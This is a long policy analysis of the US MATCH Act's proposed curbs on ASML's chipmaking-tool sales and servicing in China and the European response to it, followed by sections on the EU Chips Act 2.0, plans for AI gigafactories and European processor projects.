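The sponsors attached the MATCH Act to the defence bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. The South China Morning Post reported the plan in July in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026), which described China's reaction. Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include the MATCH Act and two companion bills on AI chips. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), this was the last approval the sponsors needed.

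A few days later the bill seemed likely to be delayed. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, had said it was too broad, needed amending and might have to wait until 2027. The negotiated defence bill came out that evening and included the MATCH Act. The House Rules Committee was due to take up the defence bill on 9 December, with final votes in both chambers to follow. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the controls within days.

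The bill is not yet law. Techkoll mentions concern that Congress might link the defence bill to a temporary budget at the end of the year, which could raise the risk of a government shutdown. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if it has not passed by then. If the president signed it on 31 December 2026 with the committee's timetable unchanged, the allies' deadline would be 28 August 2027, or 27 October with the extension.

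### The sponsors' case

The sponsors mainly argue that Chinese chipmakers still need allied tools, above all lithography machines. Existing controls restrict new sales, but Chinese factories bought many machines before those controls took effect. Restricting maintenance is the only export control that would reduce what these machines can produce.

This is a strong argument if the aim is to limit the number of AI chips China can make. Multiple exposure requires very precise alignment, so a poorly maintained machine would spoil more chips even before it broke down. Any Chinese firm would also need time to learn to maintain machines it did not design.

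The second argument is about fairness to American companies. American toolmakers have needed licences to supply China's advanced factories since October 2022. ASML and Tokyo Electron could keep selling for some time after that, and they can still maintain much of what they have sold. The bill's stated aims include "a level global playing field". It also forbids the Commerce Secretary from using the extension in ways that would harm the technological leadership of American companies compared with allied ones.

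The complaint was more justified in 2022 than it is now, because the Netherlands and Japan have since adopted controls of their own, and Washington has regularly licensed some American sales. The clause on technological leadership also gives Europeans grounds to suspect a commercial motive, since a bill concerned only with security would not need it.

### The Dutch campaign and the meeting of 30 November

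The Dutch government has lobbied against the bill since at least the spring. By late June, Dutch ministers had travelled to Washington twice to discuss it, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). On the second trip, trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma also signed the Pax Silica Declaration.

In November the Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). In a debate on 26 November, trade minister Sjoerdsma told MPs that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He also warned that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all.

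That warning goes further than the committee text. ASML could still supply and service existing foreign-owned plants in China, and it could probably sell simpler lithography machines to ordinary Chinese factories unless the departments listed those machines. But the departments would have wide discretion to list them, since China makes few machines of any kind that compare with ASML's.

EU trade ministers met in Brussels four days after the debate. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch position, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), in which Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, relays a report by Politico. Germany, Portugal and Sweden had joined Pax Silica earlier in the year, so the opposition included governments that had been willing to join an American initiative. The report does not mention the other 21 member states,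 few of which have companies that the bill would affect.

Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, joined the ministers by video that afternoon (Council of the EU, *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade)*, 2026). Several of them raised the MATCH Act with him. But Greer does not control what Congress puts in its defence bill, which included the Act eight days later.

EU Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said after the meeting, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." He offered closer coordination "on an equal footing". Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary given existing rules and agreements, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). Jetten also said Europe had to be able to decide its own economic future.

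The bill begins with negotiations, but only allied controls with the same practical effect as the US ones would satisfy it. The Dutch government could choose the legal form of its controls and keep its own licensing office, but it could not decide which sales were safe.

The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) reports that the Commission was also considering a response in case Congress went ahead. In public, European governments have relied on persuasion. Sjoerdsma interrupted a trade mission to the United Arab Emirates for talks in Washington on 9 and 10 December, when the vote was already close.

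### Is there "no leakage"?

Šefčovič also defended the EU's existing controls as effective, saying there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU tells Washington not to impose its China chip restrictions on Europe* (2026). Whether he is right depends on what counts as leakage.

The claim is plausible for complete machines. An EUV machine weighs well over 100 tonnes, and ASML's own staff install it. No one is publicly known to have diverted one to China, and Europe has no counterpart to the alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips through Megaspeed.

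Taken literally, the claim of "no leakage" is wrong, because know-how and parts have leaked. In February 2023 ASML disclosed that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology, possibly in breach of export controls. In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian engineer who had worked for ASML to three years in prison for passing chip know-how to Russia. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML machines bought second-hand, though the prototype had not yet produced working chips.

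However, these cases do little to support the MATCH Act. Banning ASML from servicing machines in Shanghai would not stop an engineer from changing employers or a dealer from selling used parts. The ban might even put engineers in China with years of experience on ASML's machines onto the local job market.

The sponsors mostly object to sales and services that Dutch law permits. SMIC, for example, made advanced chips with machines that ASML had sold it legally. Šefčovič was responding to the charge that Europe doesn't enforce its rules, but the bill's supporters think the rules themselves are too weak.

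### What ASML earns in China

Published figures for China's share of ASML's sales range from a fifth to a third, mostly because they count different things. ASML reported worldwide sales of €32.7 billion for 2025, of which about €24.5 billion came from machines and €8.2 billion from servicing and upgrades.

| Figure | What it probably measures | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | China's share of machine sales in 2025 | €8.1 billion |
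| 27% | China's share of all sales in 2025, including servicing | €8.8 billion |
| About 20% | China's share of all sales in 2026 | Not yet known |

ASML uses the first figure. CSIS gives the second, which fits well if it includes servicing. The third comes from IO+, which does not specify a year. The figure matches ASML's October 2025 forecast to investors that Chinese sales would be much lower in 2026 after two very strong years.

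If the first two figures measure what they seem to, ASML earned between €0.5 billion and €1 billion from servicing and upgrades in China in 2025, or at most about 3% of its total sales. Losing this income would hurt ASML far less than losing machine sales, but losing the servicing could leave SMIC without production lines worth many times as much. Washington might therefore achieve more for each euro Europe loses by restricting servicing at advanced factories than by banning older machines throughout China, though such a compromise would not settle who decides on the controls.

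Estimates of the total damage also vary. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk, roughly everything ASML sold in China in 2025. The investment research firm Morningstar estimated €5 billion to €7 billion, or 15% to 21% of ASML's total sales that year. It added that demand elsewhere was strong enough for ASML to redirect most of these sales, ABC News reports.

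If that estimate is right, the Dutch MP Nicole Maes, quoted by Xinhua, exaggerated when she called the bill "disastrous" for ASML and the Dutch economy. But Morningstar's reasoning depends on the current boom in chip factories. In a downturn, ASML would have no other buyers waiting to replace its Chinese customers, who helped it through the last one in 2023. Zeiss, an ASML supplier, also warned that the American measures would disproportionately burden European technology companies and could disrupt chip supply chains.

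### Memory, substitution and the law

Benson and Linafelter raise three practical objections in their CSIS commentary, about the supply of memory chips, China's progress with its own equipment, and whether allies can legally adopt the same controls as the United States.

Memory is scarce because AI data centres use so much of it. The Chinese companies CXMT and YMTC add to the world's supply, and the bill would make it hard for them to expand or even maintain their factories. Chinese buyers would then compete for more of the memory made by Samsung, SK Hynix and the American company Micron, and prices could rise for everyone, including European carmakers. The exception for foreign-owned plants would avoid much of this problem, because Samsung and SK Hynix make a large part of their memory in China and could continue to do so, but it would not replace the output lost by CXMT and YMTC. The sponsors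 would presumably accept higher prices for a while, since high-bandwidth memory is one of the parts China most lacks for its own AI chips.

The objection about substitution is that a ban gives Chinese toolmakers guaranteed customers. A Chinese factory that can buy from ASML has little reason to test an inferior domestic machine, and toolmakers improve through such tests. The sponsors can reply that Beijing already makes its factories buy half their equipment at home, although they can still import lithography machines. The bill also tries to hold back Chinese toolmakers by cutting off their foreign components, which may include German optics and lasers.

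Neither side can prove its case, because the effect of the ban depends on how quickly China learns to build lithography machines. The ban would probably reduce Chinese output in the next few years, when a shortage of machines matters most. If China then produced an adequate DUV machine, the controls would have helped to create a competitor for ASML, and Europe would lose more from this than the United States. The bill would expire after five years, but ASML could not count on getting its customers back.

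The Netherlands can control goods outside Wassenaar, despite claims to the contrary, and has done so since 2023. Servicing is harder to control. The EU's Dual-use Regulation restricts technical assistance mainly where it could serve weapons programmes or certain military uses, and gives the Dutch government no obvious way to stop a Chinese engineer employed by ASML's Chinese subsidiary from repairing a machine with parts already in China. The Netherlands might need new legislation for that, and 240 days is a short time to pass it. Dutch licensing officials also judge each application on its merits, and near-automatic refusal for one country would be hard to reconcile with the neutral policy that ministers have described to parliament.

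American law would have fewer gaps here, because the bill would give BIS explicit authority over servicing. But BIS has lost many of the specialists who would have to write the lists, negotiate with several governments and judge whether each one's controls had the same effect, all within eight months. If BIS could not finish the assessment, it could not certify the allies, and the American controls would apply by default.

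### Do Europeans want to hold back Chinese AI?

The dispute is about the purpose of the controls as well as who decides on them, which makes it harder to settle. The bill's opening section states that AI and similar applications are "transforming military affairs and the balance of power", and that China should not be able to use American or allied tools to make the chips behind them. The bill's supporters want to slow Chinese AI as a whole because they see no reliable way to separate its civilian uses from its military ones.

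European governments have never jointly adopted the aim of slowing Chinese AI, and it is not among the three aims of the Dutch framework for chip exports. The common EU list suggests that all 27 governments see some danger in China's access to AI chips and the more precise DUV machines, but each government still decides its own licences. In their statements of November and December, Šefčovič, Jetten and Sjoerdsma defended Europe's right to decide and the quality of its controls, but did not say whether Europe wants China to have fewer AI chips.

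Some of this silence is tactical. A minister who endorsed the American aim would risk retaliation from Beijing, as the Dutch know from the Nexperia dispute, while rejecting it would strengthen support for the bill in Congress. The silence also hides disagreement among member states about how great a threat China is, and several of them mainly want to sell to it.

Europeans can also point out that Washington does not pursue the aim consistently. Faisal reports that the companion AI OVERWATCH Act would bar Nvidia from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, but the government now licenses H200 sales case by case. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that China should get earlier generations of chips so that it remains dependent on American technology. ASML could make the same argument for maintaining older DUV machines. The sponsors' best answer is that an imported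 chip gives China an advantage for a few years at most, whereas a lithography machine can print new chips for decades.

The two sides probably agree on more than the dispute suggests. Both want to keep EUV machines and the best DUV machines out of China, and the Netherlands has already restricted some upgrades that make older machines faster. They disagree about ordinary Chinese chip factories, which European governments consider a legitimate market, while the bill's sponsors think China could later use them to make AI chips. The European position is weakest on servicing at SMIC's advanced plants, because a government that blocks ASML from selling SMIC new machines for security reasons has trouble explaining why ASML should keep the old ones running.

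## The European Chips Act and its 2026 revision

Europe makes the machines at issue in the MATCH Act dispute better than anyone else, but it is much weaker at making chips. Its main plan to change this is the European Chips Act of 2023. On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the act with a new law, known as Chips Act 2.0, which would give the highest priority to a factory for advanced chips, including AI chips.

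### Three pillars and €43 billion

The Commission proposed the first Chips Act in February 2022, after a chip shortage had disrupted car plants for more than a year. The Act has three pillars. The first funds research and pilot lines, where companies can test a new process before they build a factory for it. The second lets governments subsidise factories that are the "first of a kind" in Europe, although EU law normally restricts such aid. Under the third, the Commission and national governments monitor supply and prepare for shortages together in a European Semiconductor Board.

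The Act aimed to double the EU's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030, with the help of €43 billion in public investment. According to Bruegel, the Commission controlled only €4.5 billion of that, and much of it came from existing EU research and digital programmes. National governments were supposed to provide most of the rest. By December 2025 they had received approval for €13.75 billion in state aid, by Bruegel's count. The US Commerce Department alone had awarded $33.7 billion in grants and $5.5 billion in loans by January 2025.

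The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the text of Chips Act 2.0, gives a larger figure of more than €52 billion for factory projects under way, but this includes private investment. The proposal also summarises an evaluation of the first Act, which found that "sovereignty has not yet materially improved".

### Magdeburg, Dresden and the 2030 target

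Intel planned the largest project, in Magdeburg in eastern Germany. It announced the site in March 2022 and later put the cost of two factories at €30 billion, of which the German government promised to pay almost €10 billion. Intel cancelled the project in July 2025. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said too few customers had committed to buying the chips.

TSMC is going ahead with a factory in Dresden, through a joint venture in which it owns 70% and Bosch, Infineon and the Dutch chipmaker NXP own 10% each. The factory costs more than €10 billion, and Germany is paying about half. Production is due to start in late 2027 and eventually reach 40,000 wafers a month.

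In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, published *The EU's strategy for microchips*. It cited a Commission forecast that the EU's share would rise from 9.8% in 2022 to only 11.7% in 2030. The auditors estimated that reaching 20% would require roughly quadrupling production capacity.

Even 11.7% now looks optimistic. Worldwide chip sales came to $796 billion in 2025, and industry forecasters expect $1.51 trillion in 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026). A 20% share would have been worth $159 billion in 2025 and would be worth about $300 billion in 2026. AI processors and memory account for most of the growth, and European companies make very little of either.

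The share is also a poor measure of what Europe's factories produce. The Commission puts it at less than 10%, but according to a footnote, this figure counts the revenues of companies headquartered in the EU, including makers of equipment and design software. It therefore includes ASML's sales but not the processors from Intel's plant in Leixlip, Ireland, the only factory in the EU that mass-produces chips with EUV machines. It might also exclude most of TSMC's output in Dresden.

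### Why the new factories do not make AI chips

The Dresden factory will make chips on 28- to 12-nanometre processes, mainly for cars and industrial equipment. TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 on a much newer four-nanometre-class process.

The Dresden factory could in principle make an AI chip like Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, which TSMC made on a 12-nanometre process. Such a chip would have about an eighth of the H200's speed. The V100 is about the same size as the H200's processor but has 21 billion transistors instead of 80 billion, and it performs about 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with the H200's 990 trillion.

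The owners chose these generations because Bosch, Infineon and NXP sell to carmakers, which want cheap, reliable chips and keep buying the same model for years. The Magdeburg plant would have been advanced enough to make AI processors, but their high-bandwidth memory would still have had to come from Asia or the United States.

### An open foundry for advanced chips

Article 19 of the new proposal provides for an "open foundry", a factory that makes chips to any company's design, as TSMC does. It could be a single site or a network, and it would have to both make and package advanced chips. The Commission expects pilot production at some point between 2030 and 2033. The articles do not specify a location or a company to run it.

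The proposal also supports chip design, where Europe is just as weak but the costs are much lower. The EU would expand a shared online platform that gives start-ups access to design software, and fund large research programmes called "grand challenges". One of their aims is a new generation of AI chips that use far less energy. Companies preparing a design for manufacture could also qualify for the "first of a kind" status that has mostly gone to factories. A European designer could have its chips made by TSMC, as Nvidia does, without waiting for a European factory. But chip designers need years of funding before they sell anything, and one part of the first Act's fund for start-ups ran out within two years.

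Faster permits are the cheapest measure in the proposal. The Commission found that permits and design for advanced factories take 7.5 months longer in the EU than in competing countries, and assumed that each year of delay adds 5% to the cost. On a €20 billion factory, the extra cost is:

€20 billion × 5% × 7.5 ÷ 12 = €625 million

Governments would have to decide on permits for recognised projects within 12 months of a complete application.

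### Demand for European chips

Intel's experience in Magdeburg suggests that a subsidy does not help much if nobody wants the chips. Evertiq's *Europe's Chips Act 2.0 must start with demand* (2026) presents the same argument from the business association Technology Industries of Finland. The association supports the Commission's framework but thinks its success depends on where the money goes and who decides. The Commission now describes the first Act as mainly supply-driven.

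The 2026 revision proposes a forum where carmakers, cloud companies and other users can tell chipmakers what they need, and help for public authorities that want to buy together. According to SEMI Europe, the Commission also designed a companion law on cloud computing and data centres to create demand for EU-made chips, especially AI chips.

The rules on public purchasing would have limited force. Public buyers in critical sectors could ask bidders to declare where the chips in their equipment come from and what share of the suppliers are "domestic", but any requirement based on the answers would have to be "ancillary and non-decisive" in awarding the contract. The Commission could later make these declarations compulsory for certain equipment if it found a lasting supply risk. Even then, a buyer could disregard the rules if following them would raise costs by more than 25%.

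The definition of "domestic" is also broad. It includes companies from any country that has signed the World Trade Organization's agreement on public procurement, such as the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so Nvidia and TSMC would apparently count as domestic. Nexperia probably would not while Wingtech owns it, even though it makes many of its wafers in Hamburg.

This definition is consistent with the EU's trade commitments and steers public buyers away from Chinese suppliers, but it does not encourage them to choose European AI chips over American ones.

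### Would the emergency powers have helped with Nexperia?

The Commission cites the Nexperia dispute as one reason for the new law. According to Agence Europe's *Semiconductors EU wants to secure its place in global market*, the shutdowns left "a particularly bitter taste", although a European source accepted that some "interdependence" would remain.

The Commission would pay for an early-warning platform where companies pool data about their suppliers. Each company would see only its own data and anonymous totals. Recognised factories would have to join. Other companies would have an incentive to join, because members would be exempt from the Commission's individual requests for information before a formal crisis.

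In a serious shortage, the Council could vote by qualified majority to declare a crisis for up to 12 months, and could later extend it. The Commission could then require companies to disclose their production capacity, and buy chips on behalf of several member states. It could also require recognised factories, and others that had agreed to this in return for subsidies, to fill certain orders first, even if that meant breaking existing contracts. The first Chips Act already contains similar powers, but the EU did not use them in the Nexperia dispute.

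The Chips Act's crisis powers would probably not have helped much with the Nexperia shortage. The EU can declare a crisis only if a shortage seriously harms critical sectors such as energy, health or defence, and car manufacturing is not one of them. An order to Nexperia's factory in Hamburg would also have achieved little, because wafers were available but the packaging done in Dongguan was not.

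A new preventive power is more promising. The Commission could classify an industry such as carmaking as "risk-prone" and recommend that companies find second suppliers or keep larger stocks. If companies did not do enough, the Commission could make these measures compulsory. Carmakers would have to pay for the extra stocks, but Nexperia's chips are small and cheap, so several months' supply would cost far less than a halted production line.

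None of this would help much in a shortage of AI chips. Europe has no factory that the Commission could order to make them, and if the Commission bought chips jointly for member states, it would still have to wait for TSMC's output alongside larger American customers.

### Other countries' export controls

The proposal deals with foreign export controls only indirectly. Before the Commission recognises a project, the company must give an assurance that "public service obligations" that other countries impose outside their own territory will not prevent it from meeting its duties to the EU in a shortage. An American order to serve American customers first would be an example of such an obligation.

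An introductory paragraph to the law also mentions a factory's ability to "re-export the final product", which sounds more like a reference to export controls. If the assurance covered export controls, hardly any advanced factory could give it, because nearly all use American equipment and so fall under the foreign direct product rule. The Commission probably intends the narrower meaning.

Another clause would require the European Semiconductor Board, when considering countries for semiconductor partnerships, to assess whether their export controls could limit the EU's access to technology or exports of goods made in the EU. The United States meets both descriptions, through its rules on AI chips and its pressure on ASML. But the Board only advises the Commission, and the partnerships are not binding.

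The Board could also advise on restricting the EU's own exports during a shortage, under a law the EU used for Covid-19 vaccines in 2021. The proposal adds no new means of retaliating against foreign controls.

### What a leading-edge factory would cost

The Commission's figure of €20 billion for an advanced factory is only an example, but it is close to what companies have planned elsewhere:

| Project | Cost | Time to production |
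|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona | $65 billion for three factories, or about $22 billion each | 4½ years for the first |
| Intel, Magdeburg | €30 billion for two factories, or €15 billion each | Cancelled |
| Rapidus, Japan | About ¥5 trillion, or roughly €30 billion | 5 years, if it starts in 2027 as planned |

Rapidus is the closest parallel to an independent European project. Japanese companies founded it in 2022 with government support. It had no advanced process of its own, so it uses IBM technology. A European consortium would be in a similar position. The Belgian research centre imec develops methods for future chip generations, but no company headquartered in the EU mass-produces leading-edge chips. A reasonable cost estimate would be €20 billion if TSMC, Samsung or Intel copied one of its existing factories, but €30 billion would be more realistic if Europeans had to acquire and master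 the process first.

If governments paid half, as in Dresden, the public share would be €10 billion to €15 billion. That is two to three times the Commission's €4.5 billion for the entire first Act. The new proposal sets aside about €70 million for operations, all of it for the data platform, plus some money for staff.

The rest depends on the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034, particularly a new European Competitiveness Fund. In July 2025 the Commission proposed about €51.5 billion for the fund's digital section, which also has to support AI and other technologies. The public share of a single factory would take between a fifth and nearly a third of that amount. SEMI Europe reports that the Council's position of June 2026 left all the amounts open. In November the European chip industry's association, ESIA, was still asking for money reserved for semiconductors (*Multiannual Financial Framework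 2028-2034*, 2026).

Parliament and the Council have equal say over the law, according to the European Parliament's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026). The proposal has gone to Parliament's industry committee, and the Committee of the Regions, an advisory body, planned to adopt an opinion on 2 or 3 December, according to EPP-CoR's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026). The first Act took just over 19 months from proposal to entry into force. At that pace, the new one would take effect in January 2028, when the new budget begins. If an experienced chipmaker signed up at once and built as fast as TSMC did in Arizona, production would start in mid-2032. A newcomer or a long dispute over the site would easily delay production beyond 2033.

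### The case against self-sufficiency

France, Poland, Austria and Lithuania want Europe to make advanced chips and have suggested, according to Bruegel, that European factories could soon meet at least part of European demand. Bruegel considers this unrealistic in the near future and thinks trying would repeat the main mistake of the first Act, which was to spread scarce money over targets the EU could not reach.

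Bruegel sees money as only part of the problem. A leading-edge factory needs hundreds of specialised suppliers nearby, which Taiwan and South Korea have built up over decades. It also needs engineers with practical knowledge that isn't written down, and neither country has much reason to share them. Even a successful factory would cover only one step of production, as Nexperia's dependence on Dongguan showed. Bruegel would prefer that the EU make itself indispensable to others.

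Bruegel also doubts that European customers would pay the higher price of European chips. This is convincing for car chips, but much less so for AI chips. A wafer of the H200's generation costs very roughly $17,000 and yields perhaps 40 working processors, so each one costs about $425 to make. If a European factory charged twice as much, the price of a $40,000 AI chip would rise by about 1%.

The harder problem is that Europe buys too few AI chips to fill a factory. If it spends about $8 billion a year on Nvidia's data-centre products, it gets at most 200,000 chips at $40,000 each. Making their processors would take about 5,000 wafers a year, or some 400 a month. A factory like TSMC's first one in Arizona can process around 20,000 a month. European demand for AI chips would use about 2% of that capacity, or 4% if each chip combined two processors of this size, as Nvidia's Blackwell chips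 do. A factory built for European AI would therefore need most of its orders to come from makers of phones, computers and American AI chips, who already have suppliers. Intel could not find enough such customers for Magdeburg.

### The case for some advanced production

The best argument for a European factory is that nearly all AI chips come from Taiwan, which China claims and could blockade. In a blockade, TSMC's factories in Arizona would supply American customers first, if only because Washington could order them to. A recognised factory in Europe would have to accept the Commission's priority orders. Europe needs only small volumes, which weakens the commercial case for the factory but would help in a blockade, because a modest part of its capacity could supply European hospitals, armed forces and AI companies.

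However, the factory would offer this protection only if the EU also had a chip design to manufacture, memory and somewhere to package the chips. Nvidia would have to agree to production in Europe, or a European company would need a competitive chip. The memory would probably still come from South Korea. The Commission's plan to include packaging in the open foundry is therefore sensible, and packaging would be worth building even without the factory.

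A European factory would give much less protection against American export controls, because its American equipment would bring its AI chips under American law. In a serious dispute, the United States could also cut off spare parts and maintenance, as the MATCH Act is meant to do to SMIC. It might hesitate to do this to an ally's factory, particularly one that American companies relied on, but the EU would have no legal guarantee against it.

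The Commission has not settled how much independence it wants. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's proposals, rejected the first impact assessment in January 2026 and asked the Commission to clarify how much sovereignty it sought and for which types of chips. The Board approved a revised version in March but still found too little analysis of the risk of wasting money. In November, European Parliament Research's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026) noted that the assessment still lacked operational objectives.

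In September 2025, all 27 EU governments signed a declaration calling for a stronger Chips Act. The Commission cites it to support its proposal, and Bruegel cites it to support making Europe indispensable in the chip supply chain. The governments will have to choose between the two when they negotiate the budget, because spending €10 billion on one factory would leave much less for the design companies, packaging plants and equipment makers that Europe could support sooner.

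## Plans for European AI computing capacity

A European factory for advanced AI chips is unlikely to produce anything before the 2030s. Until then, the EU hopes to gain control over AI computing mainly by running more of the data centres itself, using American chips. It is supporting very large shared data centres, funding the design of European processors, and proposing rules on which cloud companies may serve public authorities.

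These plans deal with different kinds of dependence. A hospital in Lyon that runs an AI model on Nvidia chips has to buy them or rent them from a cloud company. It also needs replacement parts, drivers and security fixes for as long as the chips are in use. American law may apply to the chips or to the cloud company. If sales stopped, the hospital could keep using its existing chips for years. If updates stopped, the chips would gradually become less secure and might not run newer models. If the hospital rented its chips, a legal order to the cloud company could end its access within a day.

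### AI factories and gigafactories

According to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), the EU's joint buyer of supercomputers, also oversees 13 small "antennas" and 19 larger "AI factories", which give start-ups and small companies computing time and free support. The most powerful AI factory, JUPITER in Germany, runs on Nvidia chips and has computing capacity equivalent to about 24,000 Nvidia H100s.

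On 30 July 2026 EuroHPC JU invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories, each at least three times as large as JUPITER once complete. The terms are in EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), although it has since moved the deadlines:

| | Medium-sized | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum capacity at opening, in H100s | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum capacity after expansion, in H100s | 75,000 | 100,000 |
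| EU money for the opening phase, per project | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money for expansion, per project | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

If all seven gigafactories reached only the minimum, their combined capacity would equal that of 600,000 H100s. The actual number of chips would be much smaller, because EuroHPC JU counts each newer chip as several H100s. Nvidia's B200 counts as 3.20 and the newer Rubin as 7.27, so a large gigafactory could reach the equivalent of 100,000 H100s with about 13,800 Rubin chips.

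xAI's data centre in Memphis already had that capacity in 2024. EuroHPC JU expects to choose winners in early 2027 and gives them 18 months to open. The first gigafactories would therefore start in the second half of 2028, possibly with less than half of what Memphis had four years earlier. However, the minimum may prove too pessimistic a guide, because bidders earn extra points for offering more.

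An informal call drew 77 proposals, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. One group preparing a formal bid consists of Nokia, the telecoms operator Telia, the AI cloud companies Nscale and Verda, and Skeleton. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group wants to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. The tender requires at least one site in such a network to reach 75,000 H100s by itself.

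Bids for the large gigafactories were due on 3 December 2026. EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for the medium-sized ones so that governments could complete their budgets and commit money, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Eighteen member states, not including the Netherlands, had joined the purchasing agreement by July.

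### Paying for computing time

The EU will buy computing time from the gigafactories for five years after they open, and national governments must at least match its payments. This gives the operators a reliable customer, but they have to raise the construction money themselves. EuroHPC JU estimates the cost at €4 billion to €5 billion or more per gigafactory.

The EU's payments also cannot exceed 17% of what a project spends on computing equipment. To receive the full €1 billion, a large gigafactory would have to spend about €5.9 billion on equipment alone (€1 billion ÷ 0.17), which is more than EuroHPC JU's lower estimates for the whole project.

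The EU has so far committed only about €1 billion of its planned €5 billion (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*). The rest depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, from which the Commission also hopes to fund chip factories.

Private customers will have to pay for most of the capacity, and they need not be European. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an opinion piece from a digital policy think tank, notes that the companies with enough demand to make the gigafactories viable probably include the American cloud companies that the EU wants to depend on less. This is a serious risk in the first years, when a large customer such as Microsoft would make borrowing much easier. Bidders must explain how they would attract more European customers over time, but European demand may not grow quickly enough.

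### American chips under European management

EuroHPC JU's table for comparing AI chips lists eight Nvidia products, two from AMD and one from Google. Bidders may propose other chips if they document the performance. EuroHPC JU encourages bidders to introduce European chips by the expansion phase but lets them judge whether the chips are good enough.

The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the gigafactories, according to *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026), published by the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. The platform describes the letters as a follow-up to the trade deal in which the EU said it intended to buy $40 billion of American AI chips. The letters may shorten delivery times, but Nvidia cannot promise that the US government will always let it export.

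The rules on who runs the gigafactories are much stricter than those on chips. A company controlled from within the EU must lead each consortium. Staff in the EU must run the critical systems, and operating data must stay there. Bidders should also plan to use European-controlled cloud and AI software within four years of opening.

Other members of a consortium may come from any OECD country, including the United States, or from a country that has joined Pax Silica. The Pax Silica provision presumably allows a company from the United Arab Emirates, which is outside the OECD, to take part. This provision is one of the few practical effects the declaration has had on EU rules.

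A large customer such as Microsoft could rent part of a gigafactory and run its own services there without meeting the sovereignty conditions that otherwise apply. The gigafactory would still have to screen the final users.

In March 2026 the European AI Forum, an association representing more than 3,000 companies, wrote to EuroHPC JU about the selection of AI gigafactories. Its letter, *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), supported the aim of making European businesses less dependent on foreign technology. The criterion that covers sovereignty has only a modest weight in the scoring, at 12% of the quality score (60% of a category worth 20%), while financial feasibility counts for 40%.

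EuroHPC JU also wants the infrastructure to be "immune from extraterritorial interferences", which is impossible with these chips. For example, BIS's limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies would apply to a gigafactory in Finland as to any other data centre.

### European processors

The EU has funded processor design since 2018 through the European Processor Initiative, a consortium of companies and research centres. Its main product is Rhea1, a general-purpose processor from the French company SiPearl, with 80 cores designed by the British company Arm. In an AI data centre, such a processor manages data and runs ordinary programs alongside the AI chips. It could replace a processor from Intel or AMD, but not an H100. SiPearl planned to launch Rhea1 in 2022 but did not send the finished design to TSMC until 2025.

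A newer project, DARE (Digital Autonomy with RISC-V in Europe), started in March 2025 with a budget of €240 million. RISC-V is an open instruction set, a published list of the basic commands a processor understands, and anyone may design a chip that uses it without paying for a licence. Export controls largely do not apply to the specification because it is public, but they can still apply to chips based on it.

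The Barcelona Supercomputing Center leads DARE, and three companies are each designing a chip for it. Openchip of Barcelona is working on an accelerator for scientific computing and AI, Axelera AI of Eindhoven on a chip for running AI models, and Codasip of Munich on a general-purpose processor. Codasip put itself up for sale four months after the project began. Axelera already sells small AI chips for cameras and factory equipment, and plans its data-centre chip, Titania, for 2028.

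### A French AI chip beside Nvidia's B200

VSORA, a start-up near Paris, has designed a data-centre chip called Jotunn8 for running finished AI models. It completed the design in autumn 2025. The table compares VSORA's published specifications with those of the B200, which Nvidia introduced in 2024:

| | VSORA Jotunn8 | Nvidia B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed at 8 bits, in trillion operations a second | 3,200 | 4,500 |
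| Total processing performance | 25,600 | 36,000 |
| Memory | 288 GB | Up to 192 GB |
| Main use | Running models | Training and running models |
| Software | VSORA's own tools | CUDA, in use since 2007 |
| Fabrication | TSMC, five-nanometre process | TSMC, four-nanometre-class process |

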